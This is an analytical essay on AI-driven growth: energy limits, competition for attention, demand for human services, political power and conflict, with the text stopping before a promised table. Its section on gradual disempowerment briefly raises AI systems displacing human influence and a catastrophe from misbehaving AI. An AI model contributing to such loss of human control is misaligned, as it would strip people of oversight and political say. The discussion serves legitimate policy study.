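Even if every town welcomed data centres, energy use could not grow forever. People use roughly 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. That is closer to 0.01 per cent than the 0.1 per cent that Korinek and Stiglitz give, so there is nearly ten times as much room for growth as their figure implies. But this adds little time when growth is fast. The number of years to reach a ceiling is

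years = log(ceiling / current use) / log(1 + growth rate)

At 30 per cent a year, energy use would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 35 years, instead of 26.

| Ceiling | Multiple of current use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Added heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs** | 60 | 139 | 16 | 6 |
| **All the sunlight reaching Earth** | 8,700 | 307 | 35 | 13 |
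| **The sun's whole output** | 19 trillion | 1,034 | 117 | 44 |

Heat could become a problem well before we run out of sunlight to use, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, but nuclear power, or solar power beamed down from orbit, adds to the total. Earth gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it would have to warm by about 0.25 per cent, or 0.7°C, to get rid of 1 per cent more heat, and by about 7°C to get rid of 10 per cent more. These rough figures leave out changes in clouds and ice, but they suggest that very large amounts of computing would have to move off the planet.

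More efficient chips would get more computing from the same energy, though physics limits that too. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each operation erased one bit, the sun's output could power about 10^47 operations a second. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would take the output of several million suns unless the computers ran much colder or avoided erasing information. If computing doubled every year from today's 10^21 operations a second, it would reach the single-sun limit in about 86 years.

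## Human attention and human-provided services

More chips and power stations can supply more computing, but they can't give people more hours in the day. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Even when a newspaper is free, reading it can take an hour.

An hour of a person's attention is a rival good, whether that person is watching a film or looking after a patient. Nurses, teachers and musicians have only so many hours to offer, just as viewers have only so many hours to watch.

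### Competing for viewers' hours

Suppose a million viewers each watch three hours of video a day, or 3 million hours in all. Ana's studio makes 100 programmes a month and Ben's makes 200. If viewers divide their time in proportion to what is on offer, Ana gets

3 million × a / (a + b)

hours a day, where a is the number of programmes she makes and b is the number Ben makes.

| | Ana's programmes | Ben's programmes | Ana's hours | Ben's hours |
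|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 100 | 200 | 1 million | 2 million |
| **Only Ana doubles output** | 200 | 200 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| **Both double output** | 200 | 400 | 1 million | 2 million |

If Ana alone uses AI to double her output, she gains half a million hours a day, all of them from Ben. He can win them back by doubling his own output with AI, which returns both studios to their original audiences but leaves each programme with half as many viewers. Real viewers don't divide their time evenly among programmes, and one hit can take most of the audience, but the total is still 3 million hours a day.

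Total viewing time can grow a little. If AI shortened the working week and people watched four hours a day instead of three, both studios could gain. But people also have to sleep, and many would rather spend their free time on something else.

There is more room to improve what people get from each hour. If better recommendations raised the value of an average hour from $1 to $1.50, the viewers in this example would together gain $1.5 million a day. Simon thought an information system could relieve the shortage of attention only if it took in more information than it gave out. An AI assistant meets this test if it reads 200 emails and passes on the five that matter, but it makes the shortage worse if it writes 200 more emails for other people to read.

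Businesses can also compete to influence filters. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Trammell lists marketing among the goods whose value depends on using more of them than one's rivals do, including the promotion of products in markets full of AI systems. If AI assistants choose what people see, sellers will try to influence the assistants. A platform funded by advertising also has a reason to recommend whatever keeps people watching, even if they would have been happier with something shorter.

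### AI-made work in the same market

AI can already win some of these contests on quality. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 participants, who designed and bought simple computer games. In the first study, people spent three rounds telling an AI coding agent how to improve basic games, such as a plain version of Tetris. An AI made the competing games by sending the same agent a single message, and it never tried out the result.

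Participants then said how much they would pay to spend at least a minute playing a redesigned game instead of the basic one, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate the amount. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. In a later study, participants also offered less for games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, than for the AI's.

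Players gain the extra ten cents from about the same amount of attention. The designers had not expected this. Before they saw the AI's idea for a game, amateurs predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Most of the designers had also enjoyed the work and were proud of it, so they would lose more than income if they lost it.

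The market for images has a similar conflict between buyers and creators. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace before and after it allowed AI-generated images. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found that these images substituted for human-made ones. Goldberg considers it a real concern that AI could push people out of such markets, but he and Lam do not think their findings support a ban, because buyers benefit.

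Readers may spend as much time on AI-made work as on human work, even if they think less of it. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. People rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but spent as long reading it. If other readers behave the same way, human writers can't count on AI labels to keep their audience from turning to AI-made work.

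### Attention from machines

AI can give attention as well as compete for it. A chatbot can listen to a worried patient at three in the morning or explain fractions for the tenth time, and many copies can do so at once. When only people can provide one-to-one attention, every hour that one person receives is an hour that someone else gives. If ten people each offer two hours a day and the richest of them buys ten of those 20 hours, the other nine share the remaining ten. AI can add hours without taking them from anyone.

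How well AI replaces human attention depends on what the recipient wants. Someone who needs a ride mostly wants to get there, and Trammell thinks many people already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver. But a lonely parent who hopes for a visit from a son or daughter wants that particular person. The visit means something partly because the visitor gave up an afternoon for it, while a chatbot that can talk to everyone at once gives up very little by talking to one person.

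Many services combine work that AI could do with attention that people want from a human. A patient may want the most accurate diagnosis available and also want a doctor to deliver bad news in person. AI could make the diagnosis and leave the doctor more time for the conversation.

People's choices about AI also affect those around them. If Ben spends his evenings with a chatbot, Ana loses time with him even if she never uses one. If AI does his paperwork, he has more time for her.

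### Imas's case for human services

Imas expects spending to move towards relational goods, which buyers value partly because a human provides them. His examples include nursing, teaching, therapy and handmade clothes. He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its work, then went back to hiring more baristas per store because it found that customers valued hospitality.

Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Machines made food cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so spending and jobs moved to manufacturing and then to services, a shift economists call structural change.

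Two effects could have caused past structural change. One is a price effect, Baumol's cost disease, in which services such as haircuts take up more of people's spending as machine-made goods get cheaper. The other is an income effect, in which people who have become richer choose different things, such as a restaurant meal instead of more groceries. Imas cites a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that income effects explain over 75 per cent of the change. If AI makes people much richer, the same effect could shift their spending towards whatever richer people want more of.

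It is less clear that they will want more human contact. In the past, most services needed human workers, whether or not customers cared about dealing with a person. A family that started going to restaurants as it got richer may have wanted good food it didn't have to cook, and may have been just as happy with a robot in the kitchen. The 75 per cent figure helps explain why spending moved to services, but it can't be used to separate a taste for the service from a taste for the person providing it.

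The same problem affects Imas's evidence about rich households. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. All three involve people, but they also offer other things that money can buy.

### Will people pay extra for a human?

In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, participants bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and how many copies there were. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, even when they know only one copy exists. This would make AI-made goods less attractive to people who want what others cannot have.

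In June 2026, Imas described the result differently on Patel's podcast. He said that when the number of copies rose from one to 500, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but there was "no difference" for the AI-made one. Both accounts could be right if the 21 per cent gain for AI-made art was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Exclusivity seems to add more value to a human-made print in both accounts, but they differ on whether it adds any to an AI-made one.

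Surveys and rating experiments also find a preference for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less when it was labelled as AI-made. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a maker who has feelings and intentions. Columbia Business School reports another labelling experiment in which work made by a human and an AI together fell in between. That result is encouraging for jobs in which a person does only part of the work.

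The preference is much harder to find when people spend their own money. Abel and Johnson asked their readers how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish the story, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two labels. Conlon and Schwardmann told some players whether a person or an AI had designed each game and left the rest to guess. Players valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than people's when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Those who had to guess could not tell the two kinds apart, so the label gave the others new information.

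This is good evidence against a large preference for human-designed games, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true effect of the label could be as large as 6 or 7 cents in favour of human designers, enough to cancel the AI's advantage.

The games are also a weak test of Imas's broader argument, because players never met the designers and an AI had written the code for every game. A game is closer to the machine-made goods that Imas expects to become cheap than to nursing or teaching. The result is more of a problem for people who hope to keep earning a living from games, stock images or other digital work that people buy without contact with its maker.

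### Trammell's case for new machine-made goods

Trammell accepts that even a mild preference for human services could, in principle, lead people to spend nearly all their money on them. A formula from his essay shows how. A person's satisfaction is

U = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services and e is about 2.718. N is a ceiling, the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever provide. Human services can never add more than 1.

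Prices are proportional to the satisfaction one more unit brings, which is e^(−K/N) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Total spending on each is therefore proportional to that value times its quantity. If L stays at 1 because the number of people does not grow, spending divides as follows.

| | Machine-made goods (K) | Ceiling (N) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
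| **Starting point** | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| **Five times the goods** | 50 | 10 | 52% |
| **Ten times the goods** | 100 | 10 | 99% |
| **Ten times the goods, and new kinds of goods** | 100 | 100 | 1% |

In the first three rows, machines keep making more of the same goods. People eventually have so many that another unit is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend their money on the few human services available. In the last row, inventors have created new goods that people want more than additional units of the old ones. The quantity of goods is the same as in the third row, but people spend 1 per cent of their money on human services instead of 99 per cent.

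Trammell thinks the last row is closer to what has happened so far. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that people can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, while a song always takes a singer's time. They predict that people will one day spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy new goods such as cars and smartphones instead. AI could speed up the arrival of new goods by inventing them as well as making them.

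The same has happened to branded goods. Coca-Cola can limit the supply of its original drink to keep the price up, but that drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today. Its share fell because competitors kept inventing new drinks that enough customers liked.

Trammell's argument about time is closely related to Simon's. A concert takes up the listener's evening as well as the musician's, so as machine-made entertainment gets better, going to the concert means giving up more. If the alternative is good enough, people won't go even if the ticket is free. In Trammell's simplest version, people eventually spend no time on human services. That conclusion is too strong because it assumes the tenth hour with other people is worth as much as the first. Someone who had seen no one all week might still choose time with a friend over even the best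 film.

Computers have long played chess better than any human, but Trammell concedes that people still spend more in total to watch humans play. He also grants that invention might never produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. But if a few stars earned most of the money spent on human services, other workers would gain little.

### Where they disagree

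The dispute is partly about what counts as a human service. Trammell often uses performers as his example, and arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of American GDP. Imas includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, and says these more relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. But his total counts whole sectors, so it includes hospital billing clerks as well as nurses. On Patel's podcast, he described a doctor's job as mostly insurance forms and phone calls, with only a small part spent talking to patients. If AI does the rest, the number of jobs will depend on how much people will pay for that small part.

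Imas and Trammell also emphasise different findings from the same study by the economist Joachim Hubmer. Imas emphasises that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services. Trammell emphasises that workers' share of national income has nevertheless fallen as the country has got richer, because new technology has created more uses for machines. Commenting on Imas's essay, Trammell argued that today's billionaires are a poor guide to what people will buy once everyone is much richer. Rich people in medieval England would have been an equally poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money today, because so many of the things Americans buy did not exist then.

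Imas answers that medieval buyers had few machine-made alternatives, while today's billionaires can have almost anything and still choose handmade clothes and food. He also thinks craft workers lost customers to factories because most families could afford only the cheaper product, and that richer families may go back to human-made goods. This could explain some of the decline in crafts, but not why households that could afford a live musician spend most evenings with a screen.

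People could keep earning money even if Trammell is right that workers' share of income will fall. In Restrepo's model, their pay holds steady even as that share approaches zero. But Trammell thinks pay could also fall to zero, for instance if people no longer wanted to spend their time on human services.

If Imas is right, human hours will be unusual among scarce resources, because nobody starts with more than 24 a day. A person without land or shares could still sell lessons or care to someone richer. Growth would then raise the pay of people whose company others want, but it would also make a human teacher or nurse harder to afford for anyone whose income had not kept up. For pay to rise this way, the richest would also have to spend their money, and they may prefer to save it.

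### Data that could settle the dispute

For Imas to be right, people must be willing to pay more for a service when a human provides it, even if a machine does the job better. This premium must also grow as people get richer, and last as new products appear. For Trammell to be right, machine-made inventions must keep coming fast enough that people don't tire of them, and must replace human services instead of making them more enjoyable, as better loudspeakers did for concerts.

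On Patel's podcast, Imas said that economists lack the data on demand to tell which of these futures is more likely. He suggested conjoint studies, in which people choose between versions of a service that differ in price and in the tasks a human does. One version of a medical appointment might be fully automated, and another might use a doctor only to deliver the diagnosis. The choices would show how much patients would pay to hear the diagnosis from a doctor, and how many would give that up as the price rose.

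*Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered experiment in which people bid on artworks and on mugs with poems on them, and some bidders are told whether a human or an AI made each item. Unlike people answering a survey, the bidders have to pay, but the case for a human premium is easiest to make in art. We would learn more about jobs from similar tests of tutoring, therapy and home care.

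A single auction also cannot show what happens as people get richer or as new products appear. To study the effect of income, researchers could measure how much of lottery winners' extra spending goes to human services that a machine could have provided. To study the effect of new products, they could compare cities that get driverless taxis or AI tutors early with similar cities that get them later. If households in the early cities stopped paying for human drivers and tutors and spent the savings on other human services, that would support Imas. Spending the savings on machine-made goods introduced in the last few years would support Trammell's view.

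## Political control: a fixed total or a variable one

A richer country can afford more nurses and teachers, but it still has only one government at a time. If two parties each want to run the country for the next four years, one will have to wait, however fast the economy grows. Which party governs matters because its decisions on taxes, land and data centres affect who gets other resources.

Political control looks like the beach house when "power" means power over, the ability to make other people do what they otherwise wouldn't. But "power" can also mean power to, the ability to get something done, and researchers have formalized a version of this as a quantity called POWER. A new electricity grid gives a million households the power to light their homes without taking anything from anyone. An official who can cut off a town's supply has power over the town, which loses some control of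 its own affairs.

### Can a society produce more power?

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small, privileged group was gaining control of American society. Another sociologist, Talcott Parsons, objected to Mills's idea of power as well as to his evidence. According to Parsons, Mills saw power as zero-sum, meaning that the total is fixed and one group can get its way only by stopping others from getting theirs. Parsons thought power was variable-sum, meaning that the total can grow or shrink, and that people have to produce power before they can divide it, as they do with wealth.

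Parsons based this idea on a comparison with banks (Read, 2011, *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*). Savers trust a bank with their money, the bank lends it to firms, and the firms' investments can make the economy grow. Similarly, citizens who trust a government agree to pay taxes and obey laws, which lets it do things none of them could do alone. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the US government's role in the economy in the 1930s.

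The process can also reverse. Credit collapses when too many savers panic and withdraw their money, and Parsons thought the anti-communist accusations of the McCarthy era had damaged trust in government in a similar way. When nobody is creating new power, one group's gain is another's loss, so Parsons could treat the zero-sum view as a special case.

Mills could still be right, because a society could produce more power every year while a small elite took all of it. Read compares Parsons to an economist who can track a country's total output but can't say what a typical household earns. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, around 3000 BC. They were militarily and economically stronger than earlier societies, but Mann thinks most people lost out because they could no longer escape their rulers.

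Read still prefers the variable-sum view. He does not require everyone to gain, since that would rule out any reform that took power from the people who had most of it.

### An election, a treaty and a flood agency

An election is constant-sum if we look only at who takes office. The political scientist William Riker recommended studying democratic politics this way to concentrate on how to win. But this approach leaves out why the losers accept defeat. Read draws on the sociologist Mark Haugaard, who argues that they accept it because the rules give them a chance to win next time.

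Suppose a term in office is worth 100 to either party and each wins half the elections, so each averages 50 a term. If they instead fought for office with even chances, and the fighting reduced its value to 60, each would average 30. Each party therefore averages 20 more a term with elections, even though every election has a loser. But a party that never wins gets nothing from elections and could expect 30 from fighting, so it has little reason to respect the results. Read likewise doubts that democracy increases everyone's power when it produces permanent losers.

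Two countries can gain power over each other at the same time, a point Read credits to David Baldwin, a scholar of international relations. If two countries that share a lake sign a treaty to stop dumping waste in it, each gives up some freedom in return for a cleaner lake and a say over the other's factories. A treaty that only moved a border would instead give one country the land that the other lost.

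A new public agency can create power and give people something new to compete for. Suppose a government sets up an agency to build flood defences. The agency can protect a valley that no family could have protected alone, but it may force some families to sell their land, and those families lose unless it compensates them fully. Whoever appoints the agency's head can decide which valley gets its defences first.

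### A larger budget with the same votes

Suppose a parliament has three blocs with 49, 49 and 2 seats, and passing a budget takes 51 votes. No bloc can pass one alone, but any two can. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often a bloc could turn a winning group into a losing one by leaving. Each bloc can do this in two of the three possible pairs, and no bloc can do it when all three vote together. Each bloc therefore has one third of the voting power, including the one with only 2 seats.

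Suppose the budget is $30 billion, the winning pair divides it equally between its own voters, and every pair of blocs is equally likely to win. Each bloc then receives $10 billion on average. If growth raises the budget to $300 billion, the average rises to $100 billion, but each bloc still has one third of the voting power because its votes depend on its seats, which growth has not changed.

However, the value of outright control has risen tenfold. If one of the large blocks took two seats from the other, it would have 51 and could pass any budget it liked. With the small budget, its expected share would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion, a gain of $20 billion. With the large budget, the gain would be $200 billion, which could pay for far more campaigning, or fraud, to win the same two seats.

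The temptation may not rise as much as the money. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of spending, a rise from $10 billion to $30 billion is worth as much to a bloc's voters as a rise from $100 billion to $300 billion. Losing could also become less painful. If the majority gave the losers just 5 per cent of the larger budget, they would get $15 billion, more than any bloc could expect before. Growth therefore calms politics most when people care about what they receive and the winners have to leave something for the losers.

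### When a rival country grows faster

Countries have no parliament above them to enforce such a rule. Realists, scholars who emphasise conflict between states, conclude that power between countries is always relative. The realist Robert Gilpin accepted that two countries could both get richer but thought the effect on their relative power mattered most.

In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that a country would turn down a deal, even one with large benefits, if it expected its partner to gain more. He represented this concern with a formula:

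U = V − k × (W − V)

Here V is the country's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the country minds the difference. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives an example in which the country gains 25 and its partner gains 60. If k is 0.7, U is 0.5, so the country should accept the deal. If k were 0.8, U would be −3 and it should refuse. Lieshout points out that the formula can favour a deal that a country would reject according to Grieco's own argument. Grieco also ignored what would happen without a deal. A country facing destruction by an enemy would join an alliance that saved it, even if its ally gained far more.

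The formula doesn't explain why k should be high or low. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that countries' concern with relative gains depends on the constraints they face rather than on their preferences. According to a summary on the website E-IR, cooperation is unlikely if countries would lose little by fighting and feasible if they would lose too much. Belgium has little reason to mind if the Netherlands grows faster, because neither is likely to attack the other. If AI reduced attackers' losses, for instance by replacing soldiers with drones, countries would have more reason to worry about their rivals' growth.

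A rival can use military strength without starting a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) presents a model in which arms also influence how two countries settle their disputes. Suppose two countries each produce 100 and spend 5 on arms, which leaves each with 95. Each country's say in their disputes equals its share of their combined arms, so they begin with half each. AI then doubles the first country's output to 200 and at least doubles the rival's.

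| Rival's output | First country's say if both still spend 5% on arms | What the first country has left if it matches the rival's arms |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 190 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 6% | 50 |

If the rival grows tenfold, the first country can match the rival's arms and still have more left than the 95 it started with. If the rival grows more than 21-fold, matching it would leave the first country poorer than before. The first country could accept having less say, but if the dispute was over its own independence, that loss might outweigh its gains from growth.

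Trammell and Patel think that when growth depends on capital rather than workers, the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. It could then threaten any countries that tried to impose sanctions on it. Spending figures could also understate AI's importance, because a small technical lead might matter more than a large army if the better of two AI systems could disable the other country's weapons.

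Governments treat chips as a military resource as well as a commercial one because the same chips can run a hospital's software or search for weaknesses in another country's defences. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That summer it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent. In January 2026 the government began licensing those sales case by case, and later that year new rules restricted chip rentals too.

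A government that cared only about its lead would not have let companies sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Grieco uses k for a state's sensitivity to gaps between its gains and a rival's, and in 2025 American policy looked like a moderate k that officials kept revising. Another explanation is that some officials wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips, which would preserve American influence even if China gained more from each sale.

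A country that refuses to sell chips to a rival loses revenue and gives the rival a reason to make its own. Refusing also achieves little if a third country will sell the rival equally good chips. It makes most sense when the seller has few competitors and the rival will need years to catch up, because even a temporary lead in AI could decide a dispute.

### Do citizens keep their influence when their work isn't needed?

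Growth can also shift power from a country's citizens to its rulers. In a theory associated with the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, ruling groups share power when refusing would be worse for them. Factory owners needed workers, and workers who lived close together in cities could strike or revolt. In a chapter on AI and democracy, the political scientist Boix likewise writes that industrialisation helped create mass politics.

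von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. Rulers also needed large armies, and they found it easier to recruit soldiers and collect taxes for wars when they gave people the vote. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Employers' need for educated workers made public schooling more attractive to the rich as well.

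AI could weaken all of these reasons. Machines could do the work and fight the wars, and automated surveillance could make revolts easier to stop. Ben Garfinkel, whom Trammell and Patel cite, argues that ordinary people would then lose political power along with their economic power.

This could happen without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it "gradual disempowerment" when AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until people can no longer influence those systems. A government might first get most of its revenue from AI companies, then rely on AI to draft its laws, and later automate its police. Each step could save money but would give officials one less reason to listen to citizens. Competition could push countries in this direction. On Patel's podcast, Trammell said rules reserving political decisions for humans might be temporary,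 because a much more efficient AI-run system would probably outcompete the alternatives.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Von Knebel finds little correlation between a heavily armed population and democracy, and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy's rise. Yet the same review cites research describing democratic reforms in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as attempts by elites to prevent unrest. Oil-rich states provide some support for the argument. The Gulf states have become wealthy without becoming democratic, and democracies that depend on oil are more likely to fail. But Norway has remained democratic despite enormous oil revenues, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, also doubts that the link between taxation and representation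 is crucial.

Retired people are another partial counterexample. They supply little labour and no soldiers, but governments still look after them because they vote. Voting rights can therefore protect people whom the economy does not need, at least while the workers and soldiers around them support the same rights. The example doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone were in the same position. A democracy also can't count on noticing the danger in time. Von Knebel cites a study in which democracies that had started to become more autocratic avoided a complete breakdown only about a fifth of the time.

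It also matters who gains the power that citizens lose. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole will lose power, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, power is more likely to end up with a few people. Some people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies could also ask their AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The estimate in these rough notes is that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI.

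That seems right about the people at the top, but it offers little reassurance to anyone else. Both views also depend on how far AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption.

### Influence without work

Trammell and Patel reply that "real power" can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. Their example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They don't recommend this, but they think a society could find some way to give ordinary people enough power to demand a say in its laws. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from physical work and many now get at the gym.

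The example shows how hard it would be to find the right kind of power. A strike costs an employer money and ends when the two sides agree, but nobody can stop a virus by agreement once it is released. If millions of people could release one, a single person who wanted nothing in return could ruin everyone. The government would also have a strong reason to watch all its citizens closely, which would reduce their influence in another way. Von Knebel sees a similar problem with autonomous weapons. If they spread widely, rulers might have to take citizens seriously again, but dangerous groups would have them too.

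Spreading ownership of robots and data centres would be safer. Citizens could then withhold them, much as workers can withhold their labour, without anyone needing to threaten a massacre. Trammell and Patel favour redistributing capital itself, rather than only the income from it, partly to keep this power widely shared.

They also argue that automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of their earnings to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, but this incentive would be unnecessary under full automation. Voters also tend to see unequal income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than unequal wages.

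But easier redistribution gives the rich more to fear from elections. In one theory that von Knebel describes, elites accept democracy more readily when they can move their capital abroad to escape high taxes, and when inequality is low, because voters then demand less redistribution. Full automation could greatly increase inequality, and the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel want would stop elites from avoiding tax by moving their capital. Easier redistribution could thus make democracy harder to keep, as well as more valuable to most people. Citizens would be in a stronger position to secure a share of capital while employers and armies still needed them.

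### Making defeat less costly

A constitution can reduce what people stand to lose in an election. Suppose it requires the parliament with a $300 billion budget to spend $240 billion equally on the three blocs' voters. Each bloc then gets $80 billion whoever wins, eight times what it could expect before the economy grew. The majority controls only the remaining $60 billion, of which each bloc can expect $20 billion on average. Outright control would bring a bloc $40 billion more than it could expect on average, instead of $200 billion more.

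Vetoes protect people by letting them block decisions, but they also change who has power. If every bloc had to agree to the budget, the bloc with 2 seats could block it until it got what it wanted. If a budget needed 67 votes instead of 51, the two large blocs could pass one together, but neither could pass one with only the small bloc's support, so the small bloc would lose all its voting power while keeping its seats. The nineteenth-century American politician John C. Calhoun wanted to give each major interest a veto, which would have protected slaveholders and done nothing for the people they enslaved. Read thinks a formal requirement for consensus is worse than the problem of permanent losers it is meant to solve.

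Federalism, which divides power between a national government and regional ones, can let more than one party govern at once. If each of the three blocs has a majority in its own region, each can run schools and set building rules there, whoever controls the national parliament. Political offices are then partly reproducible, because a country can create more of them. But a regional majority can still mistreat its own minority, and some powers are hard to divide. Splitting the army into three, for example, might make civil war more likely.

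The form in which people receive money matters too. On Patel's podcast, Imas worried that if people couldn't earn a living and depended on a government cheque, it would matter far too much who was in power. He preferred giving everyone shares in companies, which they would own as property. Patel asked whether any government programme had the same weakness. He had a point, since a government that can stop a cheque may also be able to confiscate shares, but taking property from millions of owners is usually harder than failing to renew a payment. A separate risk with shares is that the government may pick companies that later fail.

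All these protections depend on people refusing to obey a ruler who ignores them. A president who wants to stay on after losing an election now needs thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate. Trammell and Patel warn that a robotic military could follow a small elite's orders even if the elite had no popular support. A country that automated its army could partly replace the safeguard of human refusal by requiring several independent bodies, such as the courts and the opposition in parliament, to approve any use of the machines at home. The machines' technical controls would have to enforce this requirement, because a ruler with a fully obedient army could ignore a purely legal one.

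## What earlier growth transitions did to conflict

Human soldiers can refuse orders or take other jobs. When farms and factories pay well, armies, rebel groups and criminal gangs find it harder to recruit. This suggests that people may fight less as they get richer, because growth makes producing goods more attractive than taking them.

A fighter gives up the wages from an ordinary job, so higher wages should reduce conflict. Economists call this the opportunity-cost effect. But growth also leaves more to take, and the rapacity effect is the increase in conflict that comes from this larger reward. Suppose a labourer earns $10 a day and could steal $8. If growth doubles both amounts, he still does better by working. If it doubles his wage but triples what he could steal, work pays $20 and theft pays $24, so he is better off stealing despite the higher wage.

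### How workers choose between producing and taking

*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) puts both effects into one model. Two industries produce goods with labour and capital, and one uses much more capital per worker than the other. Workers can also join a third group that produces nothing and takes part of what everyone else makes. Its members could be anything from car thieves to a guerrilla army that taxes the territory it holds. As the group grows, it takes a larger share of total output, but each member gets less.

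If T people take a share *a* of total output Y, each taker gets a × Y / T. Each worker earns a wage w and keeps (1 − a) × w after the takers have had their share. People switch from the worse-paid activity to the better-paid one until the two amounts are equal. If M is the income the economy would have with everyone working, output is M − w × T, and setting the two amounts equal gives

a / T = w / M

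The left side is the share of output that each taker gets. The right side is one worker's wage as a share of what the whole economy could earn. If growth doubles both w and M, the right side stays the same, and so does the number of takers. Growth that raises all incomes in the same proportion therefore does not reduce conflict in this model, because conflict depends on the workers' share of income.

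In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, there are 100 workers, and T takers get T / (150 + T) of the output. The number of takers is then 100 / s − 150, where s is the share of income that workers would earn if all 100 worked.

| Workers' share of income | Takers out of 100 | Share of output taken |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 17 | 10% |
| 55% | 32 | 17.5% |

A better technology can start this process. When the capital-intensive industry becomes more productive, it expands and draws capital and workers from the other industry. The shrinking industry releases more workers than the growing one would hire at the old wage, so wages fall while there is more to take. In another example, a 5 per cent improvement raises total output, but larger ones lower it because so many people leave work to take from others. A large enough improvement leaves even the owners of capital worse off.

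In a second version of the model, capital can't move between industries, and a higher price for the capital-intensive good raises wages. Conflict can still increase, because capital's income rises more than wages do.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war provided a test because the country exports both coffee, which farmers pick by hand, and oil, which needs few workers. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied 978 municipalities between 1988 and 2005, using a database of more than 21,000 violent events. Left-wing guerrillas were fighting the government and right-wing paramilitaries. The armed groups recruited farm workers, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. The armed groups also lived partly on oil money, and thieves drilled many holes in the main pipeline.

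The study compares changes in violence between places that produced a lot of coffee or oil and places that produced little or none, as world prices moved. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national election, does not affect this comparison. But Colombia was one of the world's largest coffee exporters, so fighting there might have raised the coffee price. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the price changes predicted by the exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. Oil did not raise this problem, because Colombia sold too little of it to influence the world price. They also used rainfall and temperature to predict how much coffee each municipality grew, in case violence had affected what farmers planted.

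The coffee price roughly halved between 1997 and 2003, and the oil price nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005. The study gives these changes as 68 and 137 per cent because it measures them in logarithms. The table shows the estimated effects in an average producing municipality, compared with places that did not produce the good.

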